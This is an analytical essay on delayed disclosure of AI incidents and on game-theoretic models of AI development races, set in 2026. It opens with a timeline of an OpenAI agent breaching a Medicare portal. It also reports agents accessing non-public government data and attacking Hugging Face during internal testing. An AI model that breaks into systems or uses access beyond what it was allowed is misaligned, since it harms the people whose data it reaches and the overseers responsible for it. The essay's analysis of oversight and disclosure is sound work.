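| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | It documented the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | Nobody yet | OpenAI's email reached a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
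| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team | It found the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | Agency executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | The team confirmed the flaw, and the agency took the portal offline |
| 17 September | Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister | The agency briefed them |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Gallagher's office told the prime minister's, and the institute contacted the agency |
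| 24 September | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and answered questions |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which is the same moment in American time.

OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to email the agency, and the news took nine more to reach the prime minister's office. Explaining why Australia heard so late means explaining each of these three delays separately, because an explanation that works for one may be impossible for another.

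According to The Straits Times, OpenAI found the breach while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack in July. It could not have reported a breach it didn't know about, so unless someone finds an earlier alert, the question about the first 54 days is why its monitoring missed the intrusion. Fear of bad publicity could explain that delay only indirectly, if it had made the company reluctant to look.

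Several explanations fit the next 29 days. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon says that OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. The email gives this some support, because in it OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, which it could say only after some investigation. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That may explain why the email went to a cybersecurity inbox and not to a minister, but technical staff could have sent the same email on 13 August.

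OpenAI may also have kept quiet until outside pressure grew. In early September, days before the email, it acknowledged the episode on the German wiki after Reuters had reported it. The timing fits this explanation, but OpenAI may already have been preparing the email. The date of the first draft would help settle this. It is much harder to argue that OpenAI meant to hide the breach permanently, because Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email.

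Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI took no more than 48 hours to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack. This shows that it could notify quickly once it had decided to, but Kwon attributed the speed to new real-time monitoring, which the company did not have for a breach recorded in old logs.

The public record does not show who at OpenAI knew in August. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI's security team had known for about three weeks by then. Altman may have known and said nothing, which would be evidence about his preferences, or the team's report may not have reached him, which would be evidence about how information got lost inside the company. An analyst therefore shouldn't write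 only that "OpenAI knew".

OpenAI's silence cannot explain the last nine days, because the email was already in a government inbox. OpenAI also wasn't alone in controlling when the public found out. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

A record like this also helps an analyst trace a claim to its source. A briefing for Gallagher on 18 September said there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI's email had used nearly the same words, and the agency was still checking its logs to see whether the company's account was complete. The briefing therefore probably repeated OpenAI's assurance rather than adding an independent finding.

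The government's emails show its delays almost hour by hour, while OpenAI's 29 days are known mainly from the testimony of an executive defending the company. Early statements can also become outdated, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* shows. In September, Marles said the agent's visits to three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government websites, some of it non-public.

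### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other

Services Australia checked OpenAI's account because a company that has broken into a government website has a reason to play down the damage. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, uses the same problem to explain why states fight. Because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But rational states can fail to reach one when each has private information, such as its true strength or resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a deal.

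Suppose two states can share a technology worth 100 or race for all of it, and a race costs each of them 10. State A has either a 50% or an 80% chance of winning. A knows which, but B thinks the two are equally likely. A weak A would get 50 − 10 = 40 from a race on average, so it will accept a share of 40. A strong A would get 80 − 10 = 70, so it will accept nothing less than 70. B has two sensible offers:

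- If B offers 70, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 30.
- If B offers 40, a weak A accepts and B keeps 60. A strong A refuses, and B gets 20 − 10 = 10 from the race. B's average is 35.

B offers 40, so there is a 50% chance of a race, even though B would rather give a strong A 70 than race against it. A strong A can tell B the truth, but B has no reason to believe it, since a weak A would say the same thing to get 70 instead of 40. This failure to agree requires both parts of Fearon's argument, private information and an incentive to lie. Without the incentive to lie, A would tell B how strong it was.

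An analyst using this explanation has to identify what one side did not know and, as Moravcsik argued, show that both sides wanted a deal.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that costs the sender the same whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that reveals something about an actor because a different kind of actor would find it too costly to imitate. The difference in cost between the two kinds of actor matters more than the total cost.

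Suppose a regulator's trust is worth 10 to any company. Letting inspectors read the logs costs a careful company 4 in staff time, but it costs a careless one 15 because the inspectors find violations and fine it. Only the careful company will open its logs, so the regulator can tell the two apart. If opening the logs cost both companies 4, both would do it and the regulator couldn't tell which was careful.

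Four of OpenAI's acts in 2026 show how the test works:

- In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI says its disclosure practices "need to expand". This is cheap talk. A company with no intention of disclosing more could have posted the same sentence.
- Kwon told the Australian hearing that the share of computing power going to alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". Giving up that much would be costly, but outsiders can't see how the company divides its chips. Until someone independent checks the figure, it is cheap talk about a costly act.
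- OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review its logs for misbehaviour, using around 7,000 AI chips. That would exceed $180 million in a year. It is a weak signal of concern about safety, because a company concerned only about its reputation might pay the same after a scandal.
- The email of 10 September comes closest to a costly signal. It led to a public apology, a hearing and plans for a new regulator. A company that put secrecy above everything else would not have sent it. But if OpenAI expected someone to find the breach anyway, sending the email cost it much less.

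A statement can be useful even when lying carries no penalty, if both sides want the same thing. Services Australia had good reason to believe OpenAI about where the flaw was, because both wanted it fixed, but less reason to believe the company about how much the agent had seen.

### Institutions that spread information

In the example of the two states, an inspector who could tell B whether A was strong would prevent the race. B would offer 70 to a strong A and 40 to a weak one, and A would accept either way. B's average would rise from 35 to 45, and A would be no worse off. This is the institutionalists' case for bodies that collect and share information. The argument assumes that an inspection reveals only whether A is strong, but a real inspector might also learn secrets that A wants to keep.

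Reporting laws are meant to deter companies from staying silent about incidents. According to Fortune, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. If Australia had had a similar rule, with the deadline counted from when the company documented the breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August at the latest, provided that the breach counted as serious. OpenAI wanted to understand the facts first, but under such a rule it would have had reason to send a short report by the deadline and a longer one later.

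Australia had no such rule, and according to HeadTopics OpenAI broke no current law. After the breach, a government review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them in November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government had not set the deadline. Companies that report on time should receive some protection from penalties, which would weaken their incentive to hide what they find. However, a deadline that starts at discovery does not address the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, and it could discourage a company from searching its logs.

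An institution may also share information with only some people. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. The Australian government published the recommendations of its review but not the findings, so outsiders cannot see what the reviewers learned.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

The argument so far suggests that more information leads to better decisions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found an exception in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of teams racing to build a transformative AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate its rules:

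1. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level.
2. The team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.
3. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

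Suppose that every team knows every capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. How safe can the leader afford to be? If it chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *d* to the laggard, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard will accept defeat if:

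(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

So the leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but winning would then be worth slightly less to it than losing, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from losing.

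At an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing, so the laggard will take almost any risk to win. The leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.2, which raises the probability of disaster to 80%. At that level, the laggard could win only by making disaster certain.

Knowing a rival's capability can change the safety level a team chooses. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *c*/2. When the rival follows this rule, a team that chooses safety level *s* wins with probability *c* − *s*. Its expected payoff is *s*(*c* − *s*), which is highest when *s* = *c*/2. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

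| Capabilities of the two teams | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Two strong teams that don't know they are close both stay fairly safe. Once they find out, each knows that a small cut in safety would win the race, and they undercut each other until little safety remains. Teams that learn they are far apart become safer, but on average this does not make up for the danger when they are close.

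In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that this result depends on two extreme assumptions. One is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, so they add a measure of how decisive a small advantage is. Suppose two nearly equal teams both choose a safety level of 0.9, and one has a 48% chance of winning. If cutting its safety level to 0.8 raises that chance only to 52%, its expected payoff falls from 0.43 to 0.42, so it stays at 0.9. In the original model, the same cut could raise its chance of winning from 0% to 100%.

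Emery and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. A less decisive race gives laggards, who take more risks, a better chance of winning, but it also reduces the reward for cutting corners. When capabilities are public, the reduced reward has the stronger effect on every team except those that are close together. When capabilities are private, teams don't know how they compare with their rivals and remain willing to take risks.

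The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a loser's AI can also do harm, the race becomes more dangerous whether or not capabilities are public. Losers tend to be the less capable teams that take the fewest safety precautions, and each team is tempted to rely on the others' safety work.

The Manhattan Project shows that ignorance of a rival can be dangerous. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations. Emery and colleagues say development took priority over safety partly because the US government did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so uncertainty about Germany can't be the whole explanation.

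Enmity also does more damage in a decisive race. Bova and colleagues study reducing it with a "windfall clause", a promise by companies to donate much of any extremely large profits. If companies at an enmity of 1 pledged half the prize to causes they valued as much as their own profits, their effective enmity would fall to 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level would then double from 0.2 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the clause after learning one another's capabilities, but ensuring that the winner pays is a commitment problem.

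To explain why a company took more risks after learning about a rival, an analyst needs to know how close the two companies thought they were and how much they thought a small lead would matter.

### The US-China channel and talks

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November.

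Trump and Xi met again in China that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement.

| Arrangement | What it could convey | What neither side can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | That an incident happened, and that it was an accident | That the other side reports every incident, or that an "accident" was unintended |
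| Dialogue | Which risks each government takes seriously | Whether the stated fears are sincere, and what secret projects exist |
| The leaders' November talks | What each leader was willing to discuss or promise in person | Whether officials and generals will follow through |
| Understanding on military decisions | An intention to keep humans involved | How much a human really decides inside the other side's command systems |

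Governments can use the channel to share only what they know. If OpenAI's agent had opened files at a Chinese ministry in June, the US government could not have warned China before OpenAI found the breach in August, and even then no US law would have required OpenAI to tell the government. China could not have known whether the US government was hiding the incident or had never heard of it.

When a government says an intrusion was an accident, its rival has little reason to believe it, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same. Handing over the agent's logs would be more convincing, but the logs might also show that the agent could find flaws no human had found, which would reveal how advanced American models were. Governments therefore have a reason to report less than they know. The race models suggest that this kind of disclosure could lead both countries to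 take more risks if they are close and the race is decisive. A report that describes the harm and the response, but not how the model caused the harm, would reveal less about capability but be harder to check.

The two countries face a similar trade-off in their dialogue. Talking about dangers they both fear is useful even if neither can prove it is sincere, because each gains if the other avoids an accident. Capabilities are a more sensitive topic, because each country could gain by exaggerating its lead to discourage the other or by hiding it to avoid provoking a response. Each country can also take months to notice the other's progress if it isn't told.

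*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are consistent, which is some evidence that the US government's position was stable, but both were easy to make and aimed partly at audiences at home.

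The military understanding is the hardest of these arrangements to assess. Only the American account of it is public, and without a text, outsiders cannot tell whether "involved" means that a person makes the decision, approves it or only watches. In November 2024, the White House published a statement that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That statement covers a narrower subject, but outsiders can compare its exact words with later conduct.

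Even an exact text would leave much hidden. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approves 200 recommendations an hour is involved in every one, but has only 18 seconds for each on average. A foreign government could look for clues in training manuals, purchases and exercises, but it could not measure how long officers spend on each recommendation.

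## Allowing for rivals' reactions

A company deciding whether to slow down has to predict what its rivals will do, and its best choice can change with that prediction. An analyst who ignores those rivals may call the company reckless when it chose the best response available, or praise it for restraint when holding back was the more profitable response.

Suppose two firms, A and B, can each race or hold back. If both do the same, each earns 60. If only one races, it takes some of the other's customers and earns 90, while the other earns 30. If either firm races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each firm 100. The chance is no higher if both race, because the danger comes from the most advanced model, whoever builds it. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

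| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 70 |
| A races | 70, 10 | 40, 40 |

A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 40 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both firms to race. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

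The firms also have a commitment problem, because each could promise to hold back but would gain 10 by breaking the promise. Better information helped in Fearon's bargaining example, but it would not help here, because both firms already know everything in the table. A fine of more than 10 for racing would lead a firm to hold back if its rival did, and a fine of more than 30 would lead it to hold back whatever its rival did.

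Now suppose the disaster would cost each firm 200 instead of 100.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | −10, 50 |
| A races | 50, −10 | 20, 20 |

A now does better by matching B's choice, whether B holds back or races. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, and the firms can reach the better one without a fine if they trust each other enough. A should hold back if it is at least 75% sure that B will.

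The game changes when the loss from a disaster reaches 150, because a firm that races alone then has an expected loss of 30 (20% of 150), equal to what it gains by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* summarises a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that has a similar condition. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable when the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

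People close to the industry disagree about whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 newsletter post by Mowshowitz, quotes both sides. The economist Samuel Hammond wrote that the leading US companies feel "locked into a prisoners dilemma". Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in effect that they are not in one, because the situation is so dangerous that if one lab stops, others will find it easier to stop too.

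In the tables, if A holds back first and B can see it, B will race in the prisoner's dilemma (for a payoff of 70 instead of 60) but hold back in the coordination game (60 instead of 50). An analyst can therefore test which game the companies are in by looking for cases in which one company visibly slowed down and checking what its rivals did next.

### When firms can adjust their speed

Real companies can speed up or slow down at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paper from September, model this for two firms:

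1. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the other firm can see it.
2. A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.
3. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits permanently. The hazard, or rate at which disasters occur, can rise with the distance above the threshold.
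4. A firm's profits grow at rate *a* with its own progress and shrink at rate *b* with its rival's, where *a* is larger than *b*.

Two level firms are pacing when they advance together along the threshold at speed *g*. The firms care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain.

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant *h* whenever capability is above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at *a* − *b* a year, but the hazard reduces their expected profits at rate *h*. If both pace, profits grow at only *g*(*a* − *b*), without danger. Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing to joint racing when:

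*h* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

If *g* is 0.5 and *a* − *b* is 0.3, the cut-off is 0.15 a year, which means about a 14% chance of disaster in the first year.

This only compares payoffs, and firms can prefer joint pacing without achieving it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that lasting joint pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same cut-off, but racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds a higher boundary, (1 − *g*)*a*.

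The boundaries differ because a firm that slows from 1 to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of growth a year. If its rival slows too, it gets (1 − *g*)*b* back, but if it slows alone it gets nothing back. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, so the upper boundary is 0.25. If the firms discount future profits at 40% a year, the two joint outcomes are worth the following multiples of current annual profit:

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
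|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Only racing |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. An analyst who sees two companies racing therefore can't conclude that they want to race. Below the upper boundary, the firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other races.

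In the bottom row, a firm with a lead gains by slowing to the threshold even if its rival never slows, because slowing removes the danger until the rival catches up. But if the firms are level and only one slows down, the other becomes the leader and the danger is the same.

Several things can move a case from one row to another:

- A higher hazard favours pacing. The reverse is less welcome, because a safety measure that cut the hazard from 0.20 to 0.10 would make lasting pacing impossible. Pacing firms face no danger, so a disaster would become more likely.
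- Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If *g* rises to 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.075 and 0.125, and pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.10. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.
- Patience favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in the race. It makes no difference to the boundaries when the hazard is constant.
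- The starting point matters too. Firms that pause above the threshold still face the hazard while they wait. At a hazard of 0.20 in the example, two level firms will wait only if safety can catch up within about seven months. Otherwise they race.

The last point is a reason to doubt that companies will slow down once their models are clearly unsafe. By then, safety may be so far behind that waiting would not be profitable.

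Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate the hazard or the rate of safety progress for real companies, so we can't tell from their model which row a company is in. An analyst can still use the model to decide which beliefs to look for: how dangerous a company thought racing was, how quickly it expected safety research to advance, and whether it expected its rivals to match a slowdown.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

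AI companies often use a model internally for months before they release it, and their rivals may not know how good it is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, and assume that a rival sees only deployed models. A firm that secretly starts to race gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races forever.

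Pacing is worth 4.0 in the example. At a hazard of 0.20, secretly racing is worth 3.6 with a one-year lag and 4.1 with a three-year lag, so pacing fails once the lag exceeds about 2.6 years. At a hazard of 0.16, just above the lower boundary, pacing can survive a lag of at most about five months. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower boundary, and can survive any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper boundary.

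Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave a reason to worry about making capabilities public, but in it each team chose its level of safety once and could not respond to a rival's later moves.

An evaluator shortens the lag only if rivals learn what it finds. The model with a lag also assumes that a system poses no danger before the firm deploys it, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, often long before release. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports it.

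### A model in which firms race at a loss

David Tan, a finance scholar, reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He uses an option game, in which players choose when to take an opportunity to invest. In his game, two players can deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the race.

Suppose AGI is worth 30 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deploying it costs 8, and there is an 80% chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same disaster and lose 200 each. Deploying first is worth (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 200) − 8 = −24, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −(0.2 × 200) = −40.

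| Cost of disaster to each player | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 200 | −24 | −40 |
| 400 | −64 | −80 |

Deploying first is better by 16 in every row, because the cost of the shared disaster cancels out. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With a disaster cost of 200, it covers any AGI worth between 10 and 60 to the winner. Doubling the disaster cost raises the upper limit to 110, so a worse disaster makes racing irrational for the group in more cases without slowing anyone down.

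Holding back becomes even harder if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a disaster is worth −200, and a player believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival go first is then worth −60, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 16 to 36. A company may therefore race because it fears a disaster, so an analyst shouldn't treat racing as evidence that its leaders think AI is safe.

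A windfall clause would help here too, but in this example the loser would have to receive about 45% of the prize for the players to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.

Both models have a shared disaster and two self-interested players, but differ in other ways:

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| If a firm holds back | Its rival may hold back too | Its rival deploys |
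| Effect of holding back on the danger | A leader can remove it for a time | None |
| Value of second place | Continuing profits | Close to zero |
| Changing course | Possible at any time | Impossible after deployment |

The first row matters most. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and compares going first with going second, so he leaves out the possibility that both players wait while safety research improves. This is like looking only at the column in the two-firm tables above where B races. In that column, A gains 30 by racing, however bad a disaster would be. Fudenberg and Koh get the same result for two firms that are level with each other if one of them is certain to race.

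The value of second place is easier to observe. Several companies now sell competing models, so a company can come second today and still earn money. But Tan's assumption is about AGI, which he expects to give the winner dominance over everyone else. A company could therefore be willing to slow down on its current products but race once it thought AGI was close.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

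On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He did not propose to halt training, and set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
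2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways of verifying compliance.

The conditions fit a company worried about being overtaken. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own without losing much of its lead, but the limits on speed depended on others. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei wanted antitrust waivers, since competition law could prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down.

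Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. A day later, he wrote that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start working to show that their systems were safe. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that he also said pacing did not mean stopping.

The others who endorsed the essay promised less. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres, so he was a supplier as well as a rival. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details remained to be worked out. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* adds that he linked the essay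 to his company's own proposal for an industry standards body.

| Leader | Promise | Condition | What followed by the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Embedded evaluators | None | Six METR researchers received access |
| Amodei | Limits on the rate of progress | Coordination, partly with government support | No binding limit on all companies |
| Altman | Evaluators with employee-like access | None stated | Agreements with four assessors |
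| Musk | Nothing specific | None | xAI signed the White House accord |
| Hassabis | Nothing specific | Details to be settled | Google signed the accord |

Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, also signed the accord.

Anthropic came closest to doing what it had promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. The researchers received company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, but can ask METR to remove certain information, including details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

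Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* identifies the evaluator as Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic would also pay for Accenture's work.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

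The endorsements alone are weak evidence that the companies would pace. In both two-firm tables, a firm gains when its rival holds back, whatever the firm itself does, so even a firm that planned to race would want to encourage its rival to pace. The evaluator agreements are better evidence, but mainly about openness. METR's reports will cover Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. If the reports don't also reveal how quickly Anthropic's internal models are improving, they will do little to shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

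Rivals matched the promise to admit evaluators more readily than they matched any slowdown. We'd expect this in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a coordination game in which companies don't yet trust one another. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need to see what a company did when it was confident that its rivals had slowed.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster that people survive, will not slow the race. The Hugging Face attack partly tests this prediction. OpenAI's pauses, Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's postponement of its next model all followed it, and Anthropic did not wait for its rivals. These responses are only weak evidence against the prediction, because the attack did little damage and most of the delays lasted weeks. They also came before anyone had AGI, and Tan expects the pressure to be strongest once someone does.

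The investor Michael Burry offered another explanation for the call to slow down. He said it was self-serving, because slowing development benefits established companies when competitors are catching up. Another critic, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, said Anthropic and OpenAI could simply agree not to build superintelligence themselves. Such an agreement would be easier in a coordination game than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would need a way to hold the other to it.

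The kind of speed limit Anthropic supports would help to test Burry's claim. When firms pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows while the follower races until it catches up. A ceiling on the capability of the most advanced models would also let followers catch up, whereas a limit on how fast each company can improve would preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei's September summary, "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", could describe either. Burry's explanation would become more plausible if Anthropic, while ahead, argued for a limit on the rate of improvement and rejected an equally safe ceiling.

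Donald Trump rejected a significant slowdown because he did not want the US to lose its lead over China. Neither model includes China as a third competitor, and the earlier result about the critical number of firms suggests that adding competitors can make them all go faster. Even two US companies that trusted each other completely might refuse to slow down if they expected a Chinese company to overtake them both.

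## Checking whether the company acted as one

The two-firm tables gave each company a single payoff for every outcome. A real company has a single payoff only if the people who run it agree or settle disagreements in a way that always produces the same ranking. Majority voting doesn't guarantee this, even when every voter is rational.

Suppose a company has a finished model and three options: release (R), limited release to a few chosen customers (L) and delay (D). Three blocs of equal size rank the options differently.

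| Bloc | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | R | L | D |
| Safety | D | R | L |
| Security | L | D | R |

The safety bloc ranks limited release last because it keeps outsiders from scrutinizing the model. The security bloc wants as few people as possible to have access, but would rather withhold the model than release it to everyone.

The commercial and safety blocs prefer R to L. The commercial and security blocs prefer L to D. The safety and security blocs prefer D to R. Whatever the company chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

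If the company votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result:

| First vote | Result if blocs vote for what they prefer in each round | Result if blocs look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| R against L | D | L |
| L against D | R | D |
| D against R | L | R |

In the first row, R beats L and then loses to D (delay), the commercial bloc's last choice. If the bloc looks ahead, it votes for L instead, and L beats D.

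If any bloc can veto a change, the company keeps whatever policy it already has, because at least one bloc prefers that policy to either alternative.

An analyst who saw this company delay one model and release the next might conclude that its managers had stopped worrying about accidents, when only the order of the votes had changed. But such cycles may be rare. If three blocs ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18. In this company, there would be no cycle if the safety bloc ranked the options from most to least cautious (D, L, R). L would then win whatever the order of the votes, and the majority's ranking would be the same as the security bloc's. An analyst could then treat the company as a single actor, even though its blocs disagreed.

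### Three theories of divided organisations

Allison's bargaining model replaces the single actor with several players:

1. A player's job influences what she wants. A head of sales thinks first of lost customers, and a head of security thinks first of stolen models.
2. Players have unequal power, which depends on their authority, information, skill and allies, and on how much effort they will spend on this issue rather than others.
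3. Rules and habits determine who takes part and at what stage.
4. The outcome may be one that nobody proposed. If some managers want no delay and others want six months, the company may wait for six weeks.

An analyst using this model asks who took part, who had a veto and who set the agenda.

Cyert and March describe a firm as a coalition of managers, employees, investors, suppliers and customers. Members stay because they get something in return, such as pay or a promise about policy. They can agree on the firm's goals partly because the goals are vague, and partly because managers attend to conflicting goals at different times. A company might satisfy its safety staff after an accident and its sales staff at the end of the quarter, without anyone reconciling the two policies. The main questions are which members the company needed, what it had promised them, and who could leave. Resource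 dependence theory covers similar questions about outside suppliers.

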